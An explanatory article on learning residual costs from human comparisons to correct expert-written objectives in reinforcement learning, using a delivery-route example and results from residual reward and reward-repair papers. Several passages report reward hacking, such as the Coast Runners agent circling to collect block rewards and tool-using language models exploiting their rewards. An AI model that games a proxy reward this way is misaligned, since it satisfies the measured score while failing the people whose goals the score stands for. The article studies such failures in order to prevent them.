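# Combining expert-specified objectives with learned residual costs in sequential decision making

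## Sequential decisions, objectives and human feedback

In sequential decision making, an automated system acts repeatedly, and each action can change the situation that follows. When nobody can write down the system's whole goal, one approach is to combine an expert-specified objective with a learned residual cost. Domain experts write the part they can state, such as travel time, fuel use or distance from a target temperature. A learning algorithm then estimates the rest, called the residual, from human feedback on the system's behaviour.

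Two fields study that setting. Engineers developed control theory to keep aircraft and industrial plants stable as conditions changed. Reinforcement learning comes from artificial intelligence and concerns programs that learn how to act from a numerical score. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) presents the two as the same problem written in different notation.

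### The decision problem

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate its timing with a retailer's stock software, which reads the stock level of every product at midnight and decides how much to reorder. The stock levels are the *state*, meaning all the available information relevant to what happens next. The order is the *action*. Customers then buy unpredictable amounts, so the model uses *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier stock levels and orders make no difference once tonight's are known.

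Each step also has a *cost*, a number that the system should keep low. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. Write c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s. The long-run cost of a policy π is then

J(π) = E( c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … )

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 10 counts as 9 if it falls one step later and as a little under 5 if it falls seven steps later. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the lowest J.

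Reinforcement learning researchers usually write the objective in terms of rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, r = −c, and the discounted sum of rewards is called the *discounted return*, so the policy with the lowest discounted cost also has the highest return. It is easy to lose a minus sign when moving between the two literatures.

More importantly, the cost of a step is a single number. Puterman and Chan mention a fantasy game in which one action may bring a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. The decision maker has to put a value on each item and then be indifferent between collections with the same total. Likewise, a harm such as waking people at dawn can influence a decision only if it has a value on the same scale as fuel and time.

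### Three delivery routes

In this example, a program called the delivery planner chooses one of three routes for a van each day. The company's experts wrote its cost in minutes, which is the *specified part* of the objective. The routes also disturb residents and block loading bays, some more than others. These are *unmodelled effects*, which matter to someone but do not appear in the specified part. When such effects are unwanted and come with doing the assigned task, they are also called side effects. The figures below are also in minutes.

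| Route | Specified cost | Unmodelled cost | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| B | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An unmodelled cost of 9 means that the people concerned, taken together, would accept up to nine extra minutes of driving to be rid of the disturbance. The unmodelled cost is the residual, which is the true total minus the specified cost. The planner starts with only the specified costs in the first column of figures, so it picks A, although B has the lowest true total, three minutes a day less than A's.

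The specified cost is still useful here, since a planner that minimised only the unmodelled cost would choose C, which has the worst total of the three. Omitting the unmodelled cost changes the ranking of A and B because A is four minutes better on the specified cost but seven worse on the unmodelled cost. Not every omission changes the decision. Had A's unmodelled cost been 5, a planner using only the specified cost would have chosen the right route anyway.

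In its simplest form this problem has one state, because the same three routes are open each morning and today's choice does not affect tomorrow's costs. With γ = 0.9, the discount weights add up to 10. Driving A every day therefore has a specified cost of 300 and a true cost of 390, while driving B every day has a specified cost of 340 and a true cost of 360. If residents grew less patient with each early van, the state would have to include their patience, and the planner would have to weigh the minutes a route takes today against the complaints it would lead to later.

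### Why a written objective is a proxy

The *true objective* is what the people concerned want optimised. A *proxy* is a number that stands in for it. The two occasionally coincide. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player typically wants. The player cares about the queen only because keeping it helps to win, so the queen needs no separate reward.

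Specifying an objective is hard in most tasks. There may be too many states for anyone to score individually, and experts tend to write what they can measure. They also choose objectives partly for mathematical convenience. A standard cost from control theory, which Vernade and colleagues use as their first example, is a weighted sum of the squared distance from a target and the squared control effort, with weights chosen by the designer. The problem has an exact solution when the dynamics are linear, which is a good reason to use this cost but not evidence that people's discomfort grows with the square of the deviation.

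Optimising a proxy too hard can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made public the best-known case, which involved the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but, as DeepMind (2020) later explained, the agent also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The optimal policy under that reward was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The failure came from the reward, not the learning algorithm. Reward hacking still occurs in language models that use tools, for which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%.

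A proxy reward can do harm even when it is close to the true reward. Van Roy gives an example with three states. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone has a reward of −1, and the prize state beyond it has a large reward M. After reaching the prize, the system returns to the ordinary state and usually stays there for a long time before it can try again. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it awards M/20. This is an understandable mistake, because being next to a prize has some value. But if the prize is large and the wait long enough, the best policy under the proxy is to stay on the stepping stone forever. That policy earns M/20 per step under the proxy, but its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy in the problem.

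One response is to write the objective more carefully, and another is to treat it as open to revision. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, regard a reward written by a person as only evidence of what people want, and people's behaviour as further evidence.

### Kinds of feedback

In a *comparison*, a person judges which of two stretches of behaviour is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Researchers often prefer comparisons to numerical scores because they assume relative judgements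 are easier to make, and Christiano and colleagues found this in some domains. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, still include ratings from 1 to 10 among the six kinds of feedback they simulate.

A comparison gives information only about what differs between the options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with two paths on a grid that both end at the goal, one across a rug and one around it. A preference for the second path rules out any reward under which crossing the rug is good, but it gives no information about the value of reaching the goal.

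In a *demonstration*, a person does the task while the system records it, as when an experienced driver takes the van along route B. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations by searching for rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour does at least as well as the alternatives. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can then find a policy for the inferred reward.

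Demonstrations require somebody who can give them. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this to sport, where a coach can give a professional athlete useful feedback without being able to perform at the same level. Giving demonstrations is also difficult when a robot has many joints and doesn't resemble a human body.

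A *correction* improves something the system has already done. A dispatcher might keep the planner's route but change the last two streets, or a worker might push a robot arm away from a glass. The push happens at only one moment, so the algorithm needs an assumption about the rest of the movement. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that fixes the two ends of the movement and bends everything between them smoothly towards the new point. The person never asked for that exact movement, so what the algorithm learns depends partly on the bending rule.

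An *intervention* happens when someone stops a running system or takes over from it. Jeon and colleagues interpret pressing the off switch as a preference for the robot doing nothing for the remaining time over carrying on with what it was about to do. Takeovers need to be interpreted more cautiously. *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, points out that people often step in only when the learner has reached a problematic or unfamiliar situation, and what they do then may not be the best possible behaviour. For example, when a driver brakes hard in front of a blocked bay, we can infer that the alternative was worse, but not that the driver likes braking.

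### From judgements to rewards

Jeon and colleagues put all of this into one form by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They link each option to some behaviour of the system and assume that people choose options with a higher reward more often. The set is explicit in a comparison, where the person sees both options, and implicit in a demonstration, where it consists of everything the person could have done. An algorithm can get an implicit set wrong. If roadworks had closed route A that morning, an algorithm without that information would wrongly treat the driver's trip along B as evidence against A.

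With two options, the usual version of this assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Let R(x) be the total reward of a stretch of behaviour x. The chance that a person prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = exp(R(x)) / ( exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y))) )

The second form is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. The probability is 50% when the totals are equal and rises towards 100% as the difference grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

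Suppose a dispatcher who knows about the residents and the loading bays compares a day on route B with a day on route A. Rewards are negative costs, so R(B) = −36 and R(A) = −39. The difference is 3, so the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95, that the dispatcher chooses B. Roughly one answer in twenty should favour A, even though the dispatcher's own objective ranks B higher. A learning algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting with the answers and searching for rewards that would make them likely.

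The probability of 0.95 depends on the routes and on an assumption about how reliably the dispatcher picks the better one. Jeon and colleagues represent this reliability with a coefficient β that multiplies the reward. The calculation above uses β = 1. With β = 0.1, the same three-minute difference gives a probability of only 0.57. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the difference between options is very large. This assumption lowers the dispatcher's probability from 0.95 to 0.91.

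The kinds of feedback also differ in how quickly they narrow down the possible rewards. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, examined this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of weights consistent with the data, because one demonstration shows a preference over many alternatives, while each piece of another kind adds a single constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best because they can rank behaviour that no sensible demonstrator would produce, and corrections came second. Emergency stops came last in both settings. This matters for a delivery company because an angry call from a resident is closer to an emergency stop than to a demonstration.

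## What it means to split an objective, and the reasons for doing it

Splitting an objective starts from an identity. For every state s and action a,

c_true(s, a) = c_spec(s, a) + c_res(s, a)

where c_spec is the specified part and c_res, the residual, is by definition c_true − c_spec. The identity holds whatever the experts wrote. Suppose they had scored the three delivery routes by their number of traffic lights, say 12, 3 and 7. The true totals of 39, 36 and 40 minutes would still equal that score plus a residual, which would now be 27, 33 and 33. A specified part of zero works too, and the residual is then the whole objective.

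*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore introduces the split "without loss of generality". This is correct, but because the identity holds for any objective, it gives no reason to split one. An argument for splitting needs a further claim about the residual, for example that it is small, simple or easy to learn from feedback, and any of these claims can be false.

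### Three readings of the plus sign

In the simplest sense, the residual is whatever is left over, as in the delivery table. This works as a definition, but nobody can calculate the residual this way in practice because the true totals are unknown.

One can also treat the specified part as a first guess at the whole objective, and the residual as a correction to that guess. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) do this in *Residual Reward Models*. Their first guess can be an engineer's rule of thumb, a reward function written by a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. They keep it fixed and train the residual on comparisons. In their toy example, a car gets a specified reward of 10 for reaching its goal and −1 for coming too close to an obstacle. The residual has to cover what is harder to write down, such as driving at a safe speed and choosing a path on which the car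 loses little speed.

In the third reading, the two parts are separate sources of value that compete. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy on a baseline reward and then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, which are recorded stretches of behaviour. Starting from the baseline narrows the set of policies considered, so people only have to make comparisons where their input matters most. The method searches for *Pareto-optimal* policies, which cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Marta and colleagues collected preferences in a user study and used them to train a policy for moving among people. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes their method as interpolating between the learned preferences and the baseline objectives.

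Interpolation requires a weight. If the delivery planner minimises driving minutes plus w times the disturbance, it chooses A when w is below 4/7, B when w is between 4/7 and 3, and C when w is above 3. All three routes are Pareto optimal, so even perfect measurements of both quantities would not determine w. Cao and colleagues consider having to tune such weights by hand a drawback of the competing-objectives approach. Their own method has no explicit weight, but it requires a similar choice about scale.

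The choice of reading matters when a designer asks people for feedback. Suppose the dispatcher compares whole days of driving, including travel time, so the answers are evidence about the true total. An algorithm that fits a separate reward to those answers and then adds the written cost counts driving time twice. The totals become 69 for A, 70 for B and 80 for C, and the planner goes back to the wrong route even though the algorithm learned the dispatcher's preferences perfectly. The correction reading avoids this mistake because the algorithm fits the *sum* of the two parts to the answers.

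### Deriving the correction

Cao and colleagues justify the correction reading with Bayes' rule. Let r₀ be the written reward, e the residual and r = r₀ + e the reward to be estimated. Let D be the set of comparisons collected so far. Bayes' rule gives

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) · p(r)

The left side is the probability of a reward function r after seeing the comparisons. The right side is the product of the likelihood, which is the probability of the comparisons if r were the true reward, and the prior, which is how plausible r was beforehand. The *maximum a posteriori* estimate is the r that makes this product largest.

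For the prior, Cao and colleagues take a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the written reward, with standard deviation σ. If the errors for different states and actions are independent, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

log p(r) = −(1/2σ²) Σ (r(s, a) − r₀(s, a))² = −(1/2σ²) Σ e(s, a)²

For the likelihood they use the Bradley-Terry model and assume that the answers are independent, so the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per comparison. Adding the two logarithms and reversing the sign turns the problem into a minimisation over e:

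minimise −Σ log P(preferred option beats rejected option, given r₀ + e) + (1/2σ²) Σ e(s, a)²

The first term is the ordinary loss for learning from comparisons, and the second penalizes the size of the residual. Because the first term includes the written reward r₀, the residual only has to account for the answers that r₀ gets wrong.

σ is how far off the experts might be, in the same units as the reward. The written rewards for routes A and B are −30 and −34, so A starts four minutes ahead. If σ is one minute and the dispatcher prefers B once, the loss is lowest with residuals of about −0.9 for A and +0.9 for B, which leaves A ahead by 2.2 minutes. Four answers in a row for B only bring the routes level. After twenty answers, nineteen of them for B, B's estimated lead is about 1.5 minutes, and its true lead is 3. With σ at three minutes, a single answer for B would have put it ahead by about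 one minute.

In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a function that keeps every residual between −1 and 1. This is simpler to train but not equivalent, because enough comparisons can outweigh a penalty but can't push a residual past a cap. If the delivery rewards stayed in minutes, capped residuals could close a gap of at most 2, so B would never overtake A.

Cao and colleagues note that the residual could not correct a written reward with a much larger spread, and would dominate one with a much smaller spread. As a safeguard, they divide the written reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation whenever that estimate exceeds 1. If the van had driven the three routes equally often, the standard deviation would be about 4.1 minutes. Dividing by it shrinks the gap between A and B to about 1, which the residual can reverse. This rescaling partly serves the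 purpose of an explicit weight in the competing-objectives reading.

### Four premises

The usual case for splitting rests on four premises, and none of them holds everywhere.

One reason to split an objective is that the residual may be simpler than the whole objective, so learning it may take less feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim that a correction may need less data when it has fewer dimensions than the full reward. They also point out that a few corrected transitions can be enough to restore good behaviour. The stepping-stone example fits this description because its proxy is wrong in only one state.

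Subtracting a reasonable first guess can also leave a residual as complicated as the original objective. Cao and colleagues test their method on a simulated four-legged robot whose true reward is U × M, where U measures how upright the body is and M how fast it moves forward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Their written reward, U − 1, covers only posture. The exact residual is 1 − U(1 − M), which still depends on both posture and speed and contains their product, although they describe it as supplying the notion of forward progress. The written reward may still help this robot in other ways.

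Another reason to split the objective is that the written part guides early exploration. A robot that starts with no reward moves aimlessly, and people learn little from comparing two clips of that. With a rough written reward, it soon does something related to the task, which Cao and colleagues argue makes the clips easier to judge. The rough reward doesn't have to be sufficient on its own. On two simulated tasks, unlocking a door and pressing a button, agents trained on written rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents that also learned a residual reached 100%.

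The guidance can still mislead the learner. For a simulated two-legged walker, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the first guess at the reward. GPT-5 included the relevant quantities (speed, posture and height) but added them together, while the true reward multiplies posture by speed. Under GPT-5's version, a walker that stands still at the right height therefore receives half the maximum reward. The speed term is also nearly flat at low speeds, so only the two posture terms guide the learner at the start of training.

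The third premise is that it is easier to hold someone accountable for a written cost. Such a cost has named terms and weights, so a resident can ask who decided that a minute of driving is worth a given amount of fuel, and somebody at the company has to answer. That kind of question is much harder to ask about a neural network trained on thousands of comparisons.

However, inspecting the written part helps predict behaviour only if the residual cannot override it. Cao and colleagues also tried a written reward with its sign reversed, and their system still reached 100% success because the residual learned to invert it. The residual corrected a bad first guess, but an auditor who read the written reward would have predicted the opposite behaviour.

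A cap on the residual gives the auditor a firmer guarantee. If the residual never exceeds b in size at any step, the policy that minimises the sum has a long-run written cost at most 2b/(1 − γ) above the lowest possible one, because switching policies changes the total residual by at most that amount. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of one minute, the excess is at most 20 discounted minutes, or two minutes a day. The company could publish this guarantee, but the planner can choose B over A only if the cap is above two minutes, so a guarantee this strict would also rule out the correction that residents need.

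The last premise is that experts know some trade-offs better than the people who give feedback. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) gives the example of language model designers, who may want simpler wording or less of a specific kind of harmful content even where users' preferences do not reflect those aims. Similarly, a dispatcher comparing two days of deliveries sees late parcels but not engine wear.

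This is a good reason to write such things down, but it conflicts with the correction reading. If the written reward is only a first guess, enough comparisons from people who cannot see engine wear will remove engine wear from the objective. A designer who wants to protect that term has to treat it as a separate objective and justify its weight.

An expert may also judge single steps well but misjudge their combined effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute many cases of reward hacking to people misjudging the cumulative effect of small rewards, or mispredicting which actions will earn the most. In their example, a traffic system uses average speed as a proxy for good flow. A traffic engineer may sensibly value speed, but the best way to raise the average may be to have vehicles block the on-ramps so that others cannot join the highway.

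### When the experts are wrong

One objection to splitting is that it biases the result toward the experts' mistakes. As the derivation shows, if no comparison involves a particular action, the penalty keeps that action's residual at zero and any error in the experts' figure goes uncorrected. A neural network may carry over corrections from similar cases, but these can make the figure better or worse. Experts are likely to make mistakes about rare situations, which comparisons are also least likely to cover.

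Even when people give feedback, starting from a wrong guess can require more of it than starting with no guess. With σ at one minute, a single answer in favour of B puts B ahead of A if there is no written reward, but it takes five in a row if the experts' figures are used. The same figures help elsewhere because they correctly place B ahead of C from the start. Whether the experts' figures save feedback overall depends on how many of the important comparisons they get right, which nobody knows in advance.

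The experimental evidence is more favourable to splitting than this example suggests. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the method coped with both purely random and reversed written rewards. With a written reward of zero, it fell behind an existing preference-learning method early in training, but that method had an extra phase of unsupervised practice that theirs left out. All of these written rewards were on a scale that the residual could correct.

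Anchoring also helps when the feedback is wrong. Cao and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time on the button-pressing task. The standard method succeeded in 16% of attempts, and the version with a hand-written first guess succeeded in 98.8%. When the teacher was wrong 15% of the time, the success rates fell to 2.3% and 46%. So the more careful a company's experts are compared with its raters, the stronger the anchor it should want.

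Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied harder cases, in which optimising the written reward leads to very poor behaviour. In these cases, fitting a correction with the ordinary comparison loss did substantially worse than their own procedure, which changes both the loss and the choice of what to compare. A bad specified part may therefore be repairable, but adding a residual is not enough on its own.

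### Learning first and weighing afterwards

An objection from economics concerns when people's trade-offs should enter the learning process. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) examine the "aligned learning premise", the belief that a model does better by a person's objective if it trains on that objective. For example, when diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, missing a case might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The common practice is to build that ratio into the training loss. The alternative is to train with an ordinary loss that ignores the ratio, then apply the ratio to the model's predicted probability of pneumonia.

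Autor and colleagues compared the two procedures on X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard set of small images, with five training runs for each version. The version trained on the weights did worse on average in every case, even though both were scored by the weighted loss, which should have favored it.

| Class given extra weight | Loss when trained with weights | Loss when weighted afterwards | Reduction |
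|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Infiltration (another lung finding) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat images | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree images | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The effect on final decisions was smaller. The score for correct classification rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain that a model has two tasks, learning how likely each diagnosis is and choosing what to report. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning. If missing pneumonia is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best report is about 92% for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is 10%, and 99% for a patient whose chance is 50%. These reports are nearly the same, so the model gains little by learning to tell the two patients apart. The trade-offs still have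 to be applied at some stage. When they were applied neither during training nor afterwards, the results were worse than with weighted training.

This is a result about prediction, and Autor and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out sequential settings. In diagnosis, it is easy to weigh the costs after predicting because the decision requires only the probability and doesn't affect which X-ray comes next. The result is still a reason to build a delivery planner the same way, so that it first learns to forecast travel times and complaints and brings in the costs only when planning a route.

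Many reinforcement learning systems have no separate forecasts. They learn the long-run value of each action under one particular reward, and those values generally can't be converted to a different reward afterwards. The reward also influences where the system goes and therefore what data it collects, so a planner trained without any objective might rarely try the routes that matter. For these systems, the X-ray result doesn't show that including the experts' costs during training does harm, but it does make it less safe to assume that including them is harmless.

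### Human feedback as a guide

Researchers combined human feedback with written rewards before the current work on residuals, often by simply adding the two. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of combining them. They had earlier built TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and presses buttons to approve or disapprove of its actions. TAMER learns to predict that feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Its agents improved quickly but often levelled off below agents that learned from a written reward. Knox and Stone described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and written reward as poor in information but flawless.

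They tested the methods on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The written reward was −1 for every time step before the goal. From nineteen people's training sessions, they took the best model of human feedback and a typical one. The most effective method added predicted approval to the agent's estimate of each action's value, but only when choosing an action. The next best method let the TAMER agent choose the action some of the time. In both, the human influence faded as training went on. Adding predicted approval to the reward, with a fading weight, also helped. When the learner received predicted approval as an extra input, it performed worse than it did with no human help.

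In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested the four successful methods on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a range of weights. The two methods that affected only the choice of action performed best on both tasks. On the pole task, adding predicted approval to the reward made no significant difference, even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that feedback worked better the more directly it influenced the choice of action, and worse the more it altered the action values the agent learned.

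Knox and Stone gave the two signals the opposite roles, so their results are not evidence against learned residuals. In their experiments the written reward defined the best behaviour and human feedback only helped the agent find it sooner, so the feedback's influence could fade to nothing without changing the goal. When the written part is incomplete, feedback is evidence about the goal itself. If the delivery planner's residual faded over the months, the planner would gradually return to route A.

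## Learning the missing part from comparisons

An algorithm that learns a residual from comparisons repeats a cycle in which the system acts, a person compares samples of its behaviour, the algorithm adjusts the residual to fit those comparisons, and the system trains on the expert's objective plus the adjusted residual. Methods differ mainly in which behaviour people compare and how freely the residual can change. These choices matter a great deal. One method reached 100% success on robot tasks in its own paper but did badly on another group's benchmark.

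### The loop in Residual Reward Models

Cao and colleagues call their method Residual Reward Models. The written reward r₀ stays fixed, and the total reward is

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + e(s, a, r₀(s, a))

where e is the output of three small neural networks trained together. The networks receive the written reward as an input, alongside the state and the action. Strictly speaking this is redundant, because r₀ already depends only on s and a, but it saves the networks from having to rediscover the experts' formula. If the experts got the strength or even the sign of the reward wrong, the right correction is a simple function of that one input.

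In the robot-arm experiments, the agent acts for 5,000 steps and stores each one in a memory. The algorithm then draws 50 pairs of 50-step clips from the memory, and a teacher picks the better clip in each pair. The algorithm fits the residual to all the teacher's choices so far and recalculates the reward of every stored step. The agent keeps learning from the relabelled memory with soft actor-critic, a standard method that reuses old experience. Without the relabelling, the agent would still be learning from rewards calculated with a bad early residual.

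A tanh function at the end of each network enforces the cap on the residual. The previous section's rule for rescaling the written reward comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a different rule, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, whatever its size. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect comparisons, because both clips have the same length and shift by the same amount, but the division can affect them greatly. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the main text's rule turns a gap of 0.3 between two actions into 3, which is more than the residual can reverse. The appendix's rule leaves the gap at 0.3, because it divides only when the standard deviation exceeds 1. Cao and colleagues say that the appendix's rule leaves their reported experiments unchanged, because their written rewards were already on a suitable scale, but anyone applying the method to a new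 problem would still have to choose between the two rules.

### Results on robot tasks

Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot arm presses a button, sweeps a puck into a hole, opens a door or unlocks a door. Two involve walking robots, and the last two repeat the button and puck tasks with camera images in place of exact positions. A scripted teacher answered the comparison queries according to a true reward hidden from the learner. The main baseline was PEBBLE, an earlier method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

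Adding a residual beat PEBBLE whether the original reward came from hand-written rules, code from GPT-5 or demonstrations. Of the three, GPT-5's rewards did best on the arm tasks with exact positions, and rewards inferred from demonstrations did best with images.

In the two camera tasks, the hand-written reward could not use the object's current position, so it only penalised the arm for leaving a corridor between its starting point, the object and the target. An agent trained on that reward alone had a success rate near 0%, but an agent trained with a residual added to the reward solved both tasks.

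The method also needed fewer comparisons. The usual budget was 5,000 over 500,000 steps. With only 500 comparisons, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with hand-written or GPT-5 rewards stayed at 85% or above. At five seconds per comparison, 5,000 would take a dispatcher about seven hours, and 500 would take about forty minutes.

The method's success rate when some answers are wrong depends on the written reward. The near-perfect result with 10% wrong answers, described in the previous section, was for hand-written rules. With GPT-5's reward the success rate was 91.3%, and with a reward from demonstrations it was only 46.5%. At 15% wrong answers, none of the three rewards gave a success rate above 49%. All of these results are still far above the standard method's.

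A teacher who erred in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts did much less damage. PEBBLE still succeeded in 71.8% of attempts, and the version with hand-written rules in 98.5%. Such a teacher makes mistakes mostly on close calls, whereas a teacher who errs at a constant rate also gets easy comparisons wrong. If one clip's reward is ten units higher, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. That answer adds about 10 to the loss, as much as fourteen answers on pairs to which the model gives even odds. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers would limit this loss to about 3, but Cao and colleagues' loss has no such allowance.

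The reversed written reward hurt more on the door-unlocking task than on the button task, where the residual learned to invert it. The method still recovered on door unlocking, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no written reward to overcome.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated teachers. In the one test with people, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons about a robot opening a window, and the residual method learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward as a guide for doubtful cases, so their answers were not fully independent of it. But in one pair of clips, most volunteers chose the one with the lower total, which Cao and colleagues explain by noting that a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy.

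In the robot trials, Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with synthetic answers and ran them on a physical arm without further training. The largest difference was in picking up a cube, where the residual method succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in none. On reaching and pushing, PEBBLE came within five percentage points of the residual method. The trials show that the policies work on real hardware, but they did not test learning on the physical robot.

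### Adding a residual or fine-tuning

When the written part is a neural network, a designer can keep training that network on comparisons instead of adding a residual. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on the button task, starting with a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations. Fine-tuning levelled off at 20% success, while freezing the same network and adding a residual reached 100%.

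They trace the failure to the change of loss function, from squared error on demonstrations in the first phase of training to the Bradley-Terry loss in the second. At the switch, the gradient (the signal used to update the network's weights) dropped to almost zero, and the reward stopped improving. A new residual network avoids the problem because it trains on one loss throughout.

This result covers only one task and one way of fine-tuning. Vanishing gradients can often be fixed, for example by resetting the network's last layer or rescaling its output, but Cao and colleagues do not report trying this. The 80-point gap therefore probably overstates the general advantage of adding a learned residual. A better reason to add one is that it also works when the written part is ordinary code, which has no trained weights to fine-tune, and leaves the experts' part readable.

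### Raising B or lowering A

Suppose a rater prefers route B to route A. Route A is four minutes better under the written rewards, but B is actually three minutes better. The correction has to shift the difference by seven minutes, which it can do by raising B's reward, lowering A's, or both.

If A and B were the only routes, this choice would not affect the decision. But suppose the company also has a route D that nobody has compared with the others. Its specified cost is 32 minutes and its unmodelled cost is 1, so its true total of 33 is the lowest.

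| Estimated reward | A | B | C | D | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −30 | −34 | −40 | −32 | A |
| Raise B by 7 | −30 | −27 | −40 | −32 | B |
| Move each by 3.5 | −33.5 | −30.5 | −40 | −32 | B |
| Lower A by 7 | −37 | −34 | −40 | −32 | D |
| True reward | −39 | −36 | −40 | −33 | D |

All three corrections fit the rater's answer equally well. With either of the first two, the planner settles on B and has no reason to try D. With the third, it tries D next and finds the best route. If D had turned out badly, another comparison would have lowered D as well.

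The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the options, so a training step moves A and B by equal amounts in opposite directions. The size penalty from the derivation in the previous section also splits the correction evenly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the split in their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair. If g(x) is the total correction over a trajectory x, with later steps discounted, they minimise

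−Σ log P(preferred beats rejected, given r₀ + g)
+ λ₁ × average of [ g(preferred)² + g(rejected)² ] over pairs that r₀ ranks correctly
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs that r₀ ranks wrongly

Here "correctly" means in agreement with the rater. The first line is the usual loss for comparisons. The λ₁ term discourages changes to the written reward where it already agrees with the rater. Where they disagree, the λ₂ term keeps the preferred option near its written value, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected one.

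In the route example, the written reward disagrees with the rater, so only the λ₂ term applies, and only to B. Suppose λ₂ is 10. The gradient from the first line, which raises B, has size at most 1, and the opposing gradient from the penalty is 20 times B's correction. B can therefore rise by at most 0.05 minutes, and nearly all of the seven minutes has to be subtracted from A.

This rule suits a written reward that is never below the true reward. The delivery costs fit because the experts left out only harms. If they had left out a benefit of route B, such as passing a depot where the driver can collect returns, the right correction would have been to raise B's reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore reduce both penalties as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so that the answers can eventually outweigh them.

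### Comparing the system with a reference policy

Preference-Based Reward Repair also changes which behaviour people compare. In Residual Reward Models, both clips come from the learning agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead have people compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, an existing policy that may be good or merely safe. In each round, they train a policy on the current total reward, record k trajectories from it and k from the reference policy, and collect a preference for each of the k² agent-reference pairs. They then refit the correction from scratch using every preference collected so far.

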